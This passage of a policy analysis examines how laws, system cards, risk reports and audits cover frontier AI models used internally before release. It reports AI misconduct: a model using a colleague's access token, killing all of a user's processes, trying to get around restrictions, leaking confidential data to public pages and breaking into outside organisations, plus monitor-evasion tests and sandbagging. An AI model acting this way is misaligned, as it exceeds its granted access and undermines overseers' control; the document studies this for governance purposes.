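The narrower text can be defended. Risk staff are most likely to understand what they have seen, and a company has legitimate reasons to limit who may disclose details of its security. Other employees also keep some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers anyone who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, so it would protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation of SB 53. The amendments may also have had a political purpose. The Assembly committee's analysis lists two business groups that opposed the bill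 and three that would oppose it unless it was amended.

For in-house models, Winshell's criticism is the stronger argument. The general law protects reports of violations, but using an unreleased model recklessly may not violate anything if the company's framework is vague. Most of the people who see that use every day are ordinary engineers. Protection is also tied to the narrow definition of critical safety incidents, so widening that definition would probably also protect more employees.

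### Whistleblowers in the EU and New York

Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission has launched a tool for tech workers to report illegal conduct confidentially to the authorities. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches. The directive protects a much larger group than California law does, including contractors, former staff and job applicants, whether or not their jobs involve work on risk.

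The example company's engineers in Dublin would therefore have better protection than their colleagues in San Francisco, who could send information to Brussels but might not be able to rely on European law if the company dismissed them. The dispute over whether the Act covers in-house models matters less for whistleblowers than for incident reports. A worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers, so she doesn't have to be right about Recital 97.

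New York's RAISE Act seems to have no equivalent of California's protections or its anonymous channel. The state's general labour law partly fills the gap by protecting employees, former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In that respect, an ordinary engineer in New York may be better protected than one in California, although she must usually try to raise the problem with her employer before going to a public body.

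### Internal use in which nothing visibly goes wrong

Incident reports do not cover ordinary internal use. From 1 May to 1 July, the example company's agent works on its successor every day. If nobody notices a fault, there is no incident to report, and a whistleblower has little to disclose unless the company has broken its own framework or the danger is already apparent. Regulators would not learn from either channel how many people use the agent, what it can access, or how much of the successor it has written.

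A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic found the break-ins only after another company's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, which is reassuring about break-ins of that kind. Sabotage of a successor model would be harder to find, because the damage might not appear until long afterwards.

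## System cards and other disclosures about unreleased models

Unless something visibly goes wrong with a model in-house, the public depends on the developer to describe how staff use it. Developers usually do this in a system card, which they publish at release, when purely internal use has already ended. Some also publish reports on their own schedule, and these are the main public source of information about models with no launch date.

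### What a system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, is about 245 pages long. More than a third of those pages assess alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Others cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, benchmark scores and the model's possible welfare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 is much shorter but covers most of the same risks.

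System cards grew out of a proposal for simpler models. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues recommended that developers publish short documents alongside released models, so that people would not use a model for tasks it did badly. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would publish safety reports on significant new public releases. California has since required a public report at deployment, and a company can use its system card for this.

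Publishing at launch suits customers, who need to know a product's limits before they rely on it, but it is less useful for understanding internal use, partly because most of the test results describe the version that customers receive. Anthropic says the results in the Mythos card come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. OpenAI likewise used the final checkpoints to reach its conclusion about GPT-5.5's ability to improve AI. Staff had already worked with earlier versions of both models, and the earlier versions of Mythos behaved worse than the final one.

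A company can publish a system card in stages. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 before the model was generally available and promised an updated version for the full launch. It also updated the GPT-5.5 card on 24 April 2026 with information about safeguards for developers' access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) page. A company could in principle publish an initial card when its staff first get a model and complete it at launch.

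### Earlier internal use in launch cards

The cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all mention internal use before release, but in very different detail.

Anthropic describes how its staff used Opus 4.6 and what went wrong. They used several snapshots widely in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, mostly for ordinary engineering, and Anthropic collected hundreds of observations. In one case, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token it recognized as someone else's, and used it. In another case, it concluded that one process was broken and shut down every process the user was running on that system.

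An older model, Opus 4.5, monitored about 10 percent of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code. A single harmful action therefore had roughly a one-in-ten chance of being monitored, though staff might have noticed it themselves. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the risk of serious sabotage was low, but left the full argument to its *Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 10 February 2026, after the launch.

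The Opus 4.7 card is much vaguer about internal use. Pistillo quotes the word "substantially" from it, which could mean use by fifty people or by everyone. The card is more specific about safeguards, judging by the passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. In one test of the ability to evade safeguards, three recent Claude models scored between 2.6 and 3.9 percent when the monitor could read their reasoning, the setting Anthropic considers closest to its current internal monitoring.

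OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on records of internal coding sessions in which staff had used GPT-5.4 Thinking or a pre-final version of GPT-5.5. The finished model continued each session from a point partway through, with a simulator standing in for outside tools so that it could not affect real systems. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in several categories, but both models reached level 3 only 0.01 percent of the time and neither reached level 4.

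OpenAI also tested how well the monitor would catch unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. It removed one category at a time from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor on cases previously rated level 3. The monitor still rated 95 percent of them at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly look at levels 3 and 4, so they might not have seen most of these cases. The company was developing further checks to flag unusual lower-level cases for them.

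OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-5.5 was inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, or that it was autonomous enough to succeed. It based this partly on the model's trouble staying coherent and keeping to a goal "during internal usage". That is reasonable evidence for deciding whether to release the model to customers, but it can't have informed the decision to let staff start using it.

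The table compares what the developers disclosed about these three models and Mythos Preview in their accounts of internal use.

| Model | When staff used it | How widely | Safeguards and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | During late-stage training | "Widely" in Claude Code | Monitoring of about 10 percent of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Before release | "Substantially" | Tests under conditions close to internal monitoring |
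| GPT-5.5 | Before the final version was ready | No figure | Monitoring after the fact, and replayed internal sessions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | "Widely" | A 24-hour review before wide use, then monitoring |

Only the Mythos account gives a start date, and none gives the number of users. The accounts show that internal use was common, but not whether it involved hundreds or thousands of people, or how many copies of the model ran at once.

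### Claude Mythos Preview's restricted access

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, no developer had initially withheld a model from the public since OpenAI did so with GPT-2, a 2019 text generator. Anthropic still published a full system card on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff got access to the model.

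The card gives an unusually open account of how internal use began. Anthropic had previously let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. It first restricted Mythos to a small group for 24 hours, because it worried that a misaligned model could do damage from inside the company's systems. Teams ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, including replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders then reviewed the findings and allowed wider use.

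The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only after staff started using the model. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions. It admits that when it first gave those versions to staff, it did not know how much risk they posed.

Some of the problems were rare but could have been serious. In monitored internal use, the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its outputs. It also put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, apparently just to show it to employees, in fewer than 0.0002 percent of outputs. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of outputs. At these rates, ten million outputs could include up to 1,000 attempts to get around restrictions and 20 leaks.

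The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the 24-hour review an important detail that others had overlooked. Anthropic says the review missed so much because automated tests don't imitate very long working sessions well, a small group can't reproduce everything a whole company does with a model, and a short deadline led testers to concentrate on the most obvious failures. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

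Mythos was no longer purely in-house, so its card doesn't show that a developer will document a model it keeps internal. Anthropic uses "released" inconsistently in the card, writing that the model "has not been released" but also that the company had decided to release it to a small number of partners. Under SB 53, giving partners a frontier model for their own work is deployment, so Anthropic had to publish a report on Mythos in April anyway, assuming the model is above the law's compute threshold.

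The law didn't require most of what Anthropic disclosed about internal use, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But if the company had not given the model to anyone outside, it would not have had to publish a report on it.

### OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model

OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model very differently on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that the model had written. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The manuscripts came from a large-scale internal deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

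A mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, and the proofs are strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability. However, they don't show whether it can find software vulnerabilities, what it can access on OpenAI's servers, how the company monitors it, or whether staff use it to build other models. A system card would normally cover at least the first of these.

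OpenAI has no obvious place to publish a system card for an unreleased model. It collects its system cards on its *Deployment safety* page, which describes them as covering "how deployed models perform in evaluations". Recent entries include GPT-6 Cyber and ChatGPT Images 2.6, both products. Anthropic's Transparency Hub similarly summarises safety tests of models Anthropic has already deployed, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

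California law did not require OpenAI to publish a safety report with the manuscripts. Under SB 53, the company did not deploy the model, because it gave outsiders only the model's output. If OpenAI has assessed catastrophic risk from using the model internally, it should send the state a confidential summary of that assessment.

A mathematician in Dublin who builds on one of the proofs from OpenAI's system is using the system's output in the EU. That might bring the system under the AI Act, but not the model inside it. Even if the Act did cover the model, the full report on its risks would go to the AI Office, not the public.

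The two cases show that the custom of publishing system cards depends little on how much a developer has revealed about a model. Mythos got a card of about 245 pages because a limited number of partners could use it. OpenAI publicly demonstrated what its mathematics model could do, but nobody outside the company could use it, so neither custom nor California law called for a card.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

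Under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also regularly publishes Risk Reports, which do not depend on a model launch. A Risk Report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and safeguards at the time of publication, whereas a system card describes one new model. The policy requires an update between reports if Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already covered.

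The reports developed from a pilot, in which Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic used evidence up to 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October. METR reviewed the report, and Anthropic published the review too. Some of the report's text was redacted.

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic devoted several sections to in-house safeguards, such as monitoring employees' coding sessions and the code changes they submit. These safeguards operate whether or not a model reaches customers. Anthropic redacted one appendix entirely, including its title, so outsiders don't know its subject.

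Risk Reports can still omit a new in-house model. They cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models, but under the current policy they cover internal models only if Anthropic determines that these could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic gave its staff the first version of Mythos on 24 February 2026. It updated its policy the same day and seems to have published the February Risk Report with the update. The most capable model discussed in that report was Opus 4.6.

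Anthropic could fairly answer that it had only just finished its 24-hour review and had not found that Mythos posed significant additional risk. By April it rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". But a company knows least about a model when staff first start using it, so a rule that depends on what the company has already determined will tend to exclude the newest models.

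Anthropic (2026) published a separate assessment of Mythos's alignment risks on the same day as the system card. Three days later, it clarified that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Until then, a careful reader could have thought the safeguards on internal use were better tested than they were.

On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers part of a later Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

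METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. People who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about this monitoring, one of the main safeguards on internal use, and could not have discovered the problem by reading more carefully. The review is therefore a good argument for giving an outside organisation access to the full text.

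### Reports on research progress

METR has also studied internal models at more than one company. Its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, estimates that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Because the report covers a fixed period, its timing doesn't depend on when companies launch models. But METR has no legal power to demand information, so it relies on developers' cooperation. Some models could also have been in internal use for much longer than the average suggests.

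Companies sometimes reveal internal use of AI when they report on their own research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. These figures are more informative about AI's role in research than most system cards.

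These disclosures are also hard to check. The News International reported on 29 November, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Things may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been using a looser definition. Outsiders can't tell which, because Google DeepMind measures its progress with an internal index.

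On 22 November OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. METR used the data to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders therefore learned that progress inside OpenAI had accelerated, possibly before all of that progress had reached products. They can't tell from a loss figure who is using a model or what safeguards it has.

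The table compares the disclosures that do not depend on a launch. No law specifically required any of them.

| Disclosure | Who decides on timing and content | What the public cannot see or check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic, under its own policy | Redacted passages, including a whole appendix in February |
| METR's October review | METR, using what Anthropic shares | Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version |
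| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR, with companies' cooperation | Anything that companies chose not to share |
| Google DeepMind's October account | Google DeepMind | How its internal index measures progress |
| OpenAI's loss record | OpenAI | The test text, which is OpenAI's own code |

### What companies promise about internal use

Companies' safety policies increasingly mention internal deployment, but they differ on when it needs a review.

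- **Anthropic.** Its policy depends on risk, because Risk Reports cover an internal model that could be significantly more dangerous than the public ones. The promise to repeat the 24-hour review is in the Mythos card.
- **OpenAI.** Its Preparedness Framework has safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but its Frontier Governance Framework assesses the risks of internal use only "in some cases".
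- **Google DeepMind.** In September 2025 it extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. A safety case is a structured argument that a company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.
- **Meta.** The second version of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Pistillo cites, defines internal deployment as covering models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". A model would stop being internal under that definition once a single partner could use it.

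These differences would matter if the example company gave its agent only to the 30 people building its successor. "Large-scale" is as unclear there as "extensively" is in SB 53. A policy based on risk fits better, but the company would still decide whether the risk was significant, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't.

In each case the developer can also rewrite the policy, and SB 53 makes a promise binding only if it is in the framework the developer publishes under that law.

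### Disclosure to investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to go public, which gives it a further reason to disclose internal risks. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must describe the material risks of investing in it. Since a 1976 Supreme Court case, information has been material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. That test does not depend on whether the company has released a model.

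An in-house model could therefore matter to investors before any customer uses it. If it broke into another company's systems, the developer might face lawsuits, lose customers or have to delay a launch. A company might also have to tell investors that its future products depend on AI systems doing much of its research, if a failure of those systems could seriously harm the business.

However, investors and the public care about different harms. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, so an incident that cost it $5 million might be too small to matter to shareholders even if it showed that a model could escape control. A risk section can also be very general, and a warning that the company's models may behave unexpectedly would give investors little information about which models staff are using now. Securities law is more useful for preventing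 a company from misleading people about a known problem than for giving them regular information about internal use.

### Reasons for waiting until launch

One reason to wait is that an unfinished model changes quickly. Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.6 card that its observations during training "largely reflect behaviors that were in the process of changing". A detailed report on a February snapshot might be out of date by March, and readers could wrongly apply its findings to the finished product. This is a good argument for describing the final model at launch, but earlier versions still need to be described because staff used them on real systems, and with Mythos those versions caused nearly all the significant incidents.

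Security is a better reason for secrecy, because a description of how a model got past its monitors could help attackers, and might teach later models to do the same if it ended up in their training data. Companies can remove such details before publishing, as Anthropic did in its Risk Reports, or give them only to people who need them. Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Disclosing when internal use starts, how many users the model has and what kinds of systems it can access should rarely help an attacker much.

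Competition is probably a stronger motive. Rivals could learn from a report on a new internal model how far ahead a company is, and details of the model's training could be trade secrets. Stix and colleagues expect companies to have growing reasons to keep their best systems to themselves, because a model that speeds up AI research gives its owner an advantage that the owner would partly lose by selling it. If they are right, some models will never launch, and a company that waits until launch to publish a system card will never publish one for those models.

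Companies also reveal the abilities of unreleased models when they want to, as OpenAI did with its mathematics manuscripts. These disclosures weaken the claim that companies must always keep such abilities secret. They don't show that a company should have to publish its training methods, which a useful report on internal use could leave out.

The best objection to an earlier card is that it might be wrong. A card for Mythos published on 24 February would have reported a dozen sets of tests and no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. It would have missed the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most, and readers might have trusted the model more as a result. A short notice at the start of internal use would avoid much of this problem if the developer made clear how little it knew and later reported what happened in the first few weeks.

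## Other triggers for disclosure and ways to check it

A model can become risky months before its launch, so researchers have proposed tying disclosure to other events, such as first internal use or a jump in ability. Under any of these triggers, a regulator would still need a way to check what a company discloses.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the frontier AI laws and bills as they stood in January 2026. It is often unclear whether the laws cover internal use. The laws provide for checks at fixed points, although the systems keep changing. Regulators also cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist.

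The uncertainty about scope has hardly changed. For the EU, Kwon and Casper rely on Pistillo's argument from Recital 97 without weighing it against the exclusion for purely internal processes, so the European gap is probably wider than they suggest. In the United States, "extensively" is still undefined, though New York's new office will be able to define it by regulation. Kwon and Casper also write that the federal Risk Evaluation Act has no way of enforcing its rules on in-house systems, which seems too strong given the bill's daily fines for refusing to cooperate.

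Lawmakers have made little progress on overseeing systems that keep changing. Illinois added an audit, but it follows a fixed annual schedule. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to tracking changes because new tools or more computing power can require a new assessment, though the company still decides which changes are material.

Regulators' access to information has improved the most. In August, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents. New York will register developers from January, and Illinois will require outside auditors from 2028. But none of these rules gives a regulator a list of the models developers use internally.

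Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. To establish that the law applies to a model, a regulator needs to know how the company trained and uses it, but the regulator can often demand this information only if the law applies. The AI Office would have the most difficulty with a company that had never released a model in Europe.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools throughout February. Kwon and Casper point out that by March the system may be substantially more capable, but the company may owe no new disclosure if it judged each change individually to be immaterial.

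Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. The example company scores its coding agent on a set of research tasks, and the version that all staff receive on 1 April scores 100. Under the company's framework, a change is material if it raises the score by at least 10 percent. Each week, engineers add a tool or some training that raises the score by 3 percent.

| Date | Score | Change from the previous week | Change since 1 April |
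|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 100 | – | – |
| 29 April | 113 | 3% | 13% |
| 27 May | 127 | 3% | 27% |
| 24 June | 143 | 3% | 43% |
| 1 July | 147 | 3% | 47% |

If the company compares each version with the previous week's, it never records a material change, even though the agent's score has risen 47 percent by the time partners get access. If it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, it has to reassess the agent every four weeks, on 29 April, 27 May and 24 June.

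The baseline therefore matters more than the size of the threshold. The company would never reach a 5 percent threshold if it measured from week to week, but it would reach a 25 percent threshold after eight weeks if it measured from the last assessment.

SB 53 leaves both choices to the developer. The Code of Practice fits the cumulative baseline better, because a company must update its Model Report when something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks, and those reasons concerned the version it assessed, not the previous week's version. But this rule applies only once a model has a Model Report, and a model used only internally may never get one.

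A score also misses some changes. If the agent gets permission in May to launch training runs, it can do much more damage, but its score may not change. The company might also adapt its agent into one version for reviewing code and another for running experiments, which then change separately. Maheshwari and colleagues, whose guide proposes a common standard for reports on internal use, would let a company report only on the riskiest of several similar models if it explains why its argument also covers the others.

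Their guide leaves minor changes, such as a single new tool or an updated prompt, to the next quarterly report. In the example, the regulator would learn of the accumulated changes on 30 June, one day before partners get the model. Maheshwari and colleagues recognise that many small changes can together require a new safety case, but someone in the company has to add them up, a step that a cumulative baseline would make automatic.

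The main objection to a cumulative baseline is the extra work. Three full assessments in a quarter would take a lot of researchers' time, and if scores vary by a few percent between runs of the same test, some reassessments would be false alarms. Maheshwari and colleagues reduce the work by letting companies reuse recent results that are still valid and update only the changed parts of the argument.

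### Seven possible triggers

The table applies seven triggers to the example model, whose training begins on 1 January and takes 90 days at a steady pace.

| Trigger | When the example model reaches it | How a company could avoid it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 July, or never | Keep the model in-house | Rushed work before launch |
| First internal use | 1 March, if the researchers do real work with it | Describe the use as testing | Reports on many short-lived snapshots |
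| 100 internal users | 1 April | Give a small team thousands of agents | Little, beyond counting accounts |
| A measured capability | When a test first shows it | Test late, or train the model to the test | Expensive tests that need regular updating |
| 10^26 operations of training compute | 31 January | Get similar abilities from less compute | Reports on models that turn out to be harmless |
| AI's share of research work | Some time after 1 May | Have a person approve each step | Detailed records of who did what |
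| A fixed calendar | 31 March, then every three months | Fit the internal phase between two dates | Reports when nothing has changed |

Training compute gives the earliest warning and is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how a model is used. The example model would trigger a notice on 31 January whether the company later gave it to all staff or deleted it, so the notice should be short.

Requiring disclosure at a model's first internal use would bring it closer to when the risk arises. But a company may try out dozens of snapshots during training, and a full report on each would be out of date within days. A company could also easily avoid the trigger by labelling real work, such as fixing bugs, as testing. A better trigger might be the first time a model gets access to production code or to the systems that train other models, because access settings leave a record.

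A threshold on the number of users is the easiest trigger to check but one of the worst targeted, because it would miss a team of 30 people building the model's successor. Kwon and Casper instead suggest a threshold on cumulative inference compute, the total computing work a company has done by running the model. This measures how much the model does rather than how many people use it.

Suppose the limit is 10^23 operations and the model needs 4 × 10^11 operations for each token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. If 50 researchers run 5,000 agents continuously, each producing 50 tokens a second, the agents use about 8.6 × 10^21 operations a day and reach the limit in under 12 days. If the same researchers only ask the model questions, generating 100,000 tokens each per day, they would take more than a century to reach it. The limit still doesn't measure danger directly,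 because a harmless agent that summarises documents could pass it just as quickly.

Capability tests track danger if they work. Kwon and Casper mention sophisticated deception and advanced abilities in biology or chemistry as possible triggers. But a company might put off a test whose result would require disclosure, and a model may deliberately underperform. Tests also become too easy as models improve.

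AI's share of research work would be the best trigger for detecting a model that helps to build its successor, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Maheshwari and colleagues list several candidates, including the computing power used for experiments designed by AI rather than by people, spending on running models compared with researchers' salaries, and staff surveys. These measures can differ widely. Dario Amodei has said that AI writes about 90 percent of Anthropic's code, as Kwon and Casper note, but code is only part of research. If the example company's agent wrote 90 percent of the code and designed 20 percent of the experiments, it would cross a 50 percent threshold for code but not for experiments.

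A fixed reporting schedule is the hardest trigger to manipulate, but also the slowest. Maheshwari and colleagues combine quarterly reports with a report due within 14 days when a new or changed model significantly undermines the previous safety case. For the rollout on 1 April, the regulator would have a report by 15 April, 76 days earlier than under California's default schedule.

No single trigger covers every important event in the example. A sensible combination would be a short notice at the compute threshold, another when a model first gets access to sensitive systems, and fuller reports every quarter. The notices would need only a few facts, so companies would have little reason to delay research to write them.

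### Whether to tie requirements to release

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies should not have to finish safety documents before each release. In his view, companies already rush their launches, so they will finish anything that blocks one on time even if the quality suffers, and safety researchers will have to drop more useful work to do it. He also thinks that most of the risk comes from internal use, and that a deadline at launch encourages people to believe a model is safe until then. He would prefer disclosure every quarter, or within a set period after each release, such as a month.

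Rules that apply only at release could also make companies slightly more inclined to keep models in-house for longer, since internal use wouldn't require a public report that invites criticism. For most models this effect is probably small, because the few weeks of staff time a report takes cost little compared with the revenue from a launch. The effect could be larger for a model that speeds up AI research, which its developer already has reasons not to sell.

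The best argument for requiring a report at launch is that a launch gives the regulator leverage. A company that wants to sell a model will first do whatever is required, but it can file a quarterly report late with no immediate consequence except a fine. A report published a month after launch would also come too late for customers. These are good reasons to keep the launch report, but they don't justify requiring nothing earlier.

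Kwon and Casper would extend the requirements for released models to comparable models used in-house. This would remove most of the advantage of keeping a model in-house, since a company would have to meet the same safety and security standards either way. They also suggest that a regulator could restrict a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies. This would work well for companies with products to launch, but it would have no effect on a company that only wants a research tool.

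Greenblatt did not want disclosure duties to start before internal use either, at least until AI greatly speeds up research. He thought the rush would be worse, the rules would have to follow increasingly complicated training processes, and companies would resist revealing models they had not launched. He considered evidence from an earlier model good enough if progress is gradual and safeguards have some margin, ideally enough to cover any model the company might train in the next six months.

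That condition is harder to meet now. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows much faster progress since early 2026 than in previous years. In the weekly example, the agent's score would more than double in six months, so safeguards designed in April would need a very large margin to still be adequate in October.

### Proposals for oversight before release

Besides an early system card, Stix and colleagues want companies to set up bodies that oversee how they use their own models. The example company's oversight body could approve the rollout to all staff on 1 April and then decide separately whether the agent may work on its successor. SB 53 arguably requires only one review, in April.

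An internal body would know the systems well and could see trade secrets without risk of a leak. But its members would work for the company they were supposed to restrain, and might find it hard to refuse a tool that gave the company a lead over its rivals. Sharing the early system card with the government is therefore an important part of the proposal.

Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, focus more on security. They argue that companies' current defences are probably too weak to stop sophisticated attackers, including foreign governments, from stealing or sabotaging internal models. They also worry that a model could run unauthorised copies of itself on company servers or corrupt the development of its successor. They recommend that the US government learn more about internal systems through expanded evaluations and share threat intelligence with companies.

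*The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) goes further and proposes requiring companies to tell the government about their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would start its evaluations earlier in development, and safety standards would become stricter as models became more capable. The article notes that biological laboratories handling dangerous pathogens must follow safety rules even if they sell nothing.

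The essay's proposal may be easier for companies to accept because it offers them something in return. The essay describes the strongest level of protection, comparable to that for nuclear weapons, as too expensive for any single company, so help from intelligence agencies would be valuable. Less demanding standards for basic models would also spare most researchers. But the case rests mainly on national security, and a government that learned about internal models for that reason might tell the public very little.

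### Registers, test data and inspectors

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on this summer's break-ins were voluntary. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said in remarks published by the institute that such reports "have proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployments.

The easiest improvement would be a confidential register of internal models. New York's register will list developers but not their models. An entry for the example model could give its training compute, the date staff first used it, a rough number of users and whether it can reach the systems that train other models. A regulator with these facts would know what to ask about. That would solve much of the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe.

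A register would contain few trade secrets, though a foreign intelligence service might use it to learn which company had the best unreleased model. Companies could reduce that risk, and the paperwork, by reporting in broad ranges and listing families of models rather than every variant. The main weakness is that a company could leave a model out. A regulator might discover this only from a whistleblower, or from electricity and chip purchases larger than the listed models would require.

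A regulator with access to the underlying test data could check a company's reasoning. California and New York receive only summaries, so they have to accept the company's description of its results. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend an annex with the prompts, the software around the model and the scoring rules, detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. They also want companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out.

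This would be especially useful when a company argues that its model is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR's main reason for thinking the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July was that they lacked this capability. Maheshwari and colleagues expect this kind of argument to weaken fastest as models improve, so a regulator would need to see new results regularly.

Test data is much more sensitive than a register. It could reveal how a company trains its models, and a description of how the company watches its own staff could help a dishonest employee. Maheshwari and colleagues propose putting information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate secrets but note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle such information. Those regulators have secure facilities and specialist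 staff, which a small state office would have to build.

Regulators are therefore limited by their staff's skills. A regulator with 500 pages of test results and nobody able to interpret them would be little better off than one with a summary. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and speed up work on technology for verifying claims about AI. States could also share experts, since their laws are similar.

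Resident inspectors would see the most. Inspectors at American nuclear plants have real-time access to monitoring data. At the example company, an inspector could have noticed on 1 May, two months before any launch document, that the agent had started training runs for its successor. She could also have compared the company's reports with what its engineers did.

The number of inspectors needed would be manageable because so few companies build these models. Two inspectors at each of six companies would be 12 people, a third of the number in the AI Office's evaluation unit in July. Recruiting them would be harder, since anyone qualified could earn far more at the companies they inspected. Inspectors who hoped to work at those companies later might also be lenient. They would also see almost everything a competitor would want to know.

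Kwon and Casper describe a milder version, in which companies keep auditable logs of changes, tests and incidents and a regulator visits periodically. This seems a better first step because the logs would show how weekly changes had added up, and researchers could keep working without waiting for approval. Permanent inspectors would be easier to justify at companies where AI already does most of the research.

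### California's 2026 audit laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent audits of AI. They set rules for auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one.

SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, which are auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. According to the statute on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider an organisation's technical expertise, its conflicts of interest and its independence from the company it assesses. Organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result.

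The same statute expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of "developing, deploying, or operating" an AI model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, accordingly calls the framework voluntary.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page defines as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs "for compliance with state law". The law has detailed rules on independence:

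- Auditors may not evaluate their own work.
- They may not seek a job with the company during the audit.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matters under audit.

The auditor's report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. This could be very useful for internal models, because a company would find it harder to show an auditor only its released products and then present the audit as complete. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to send it to the state or publish it.

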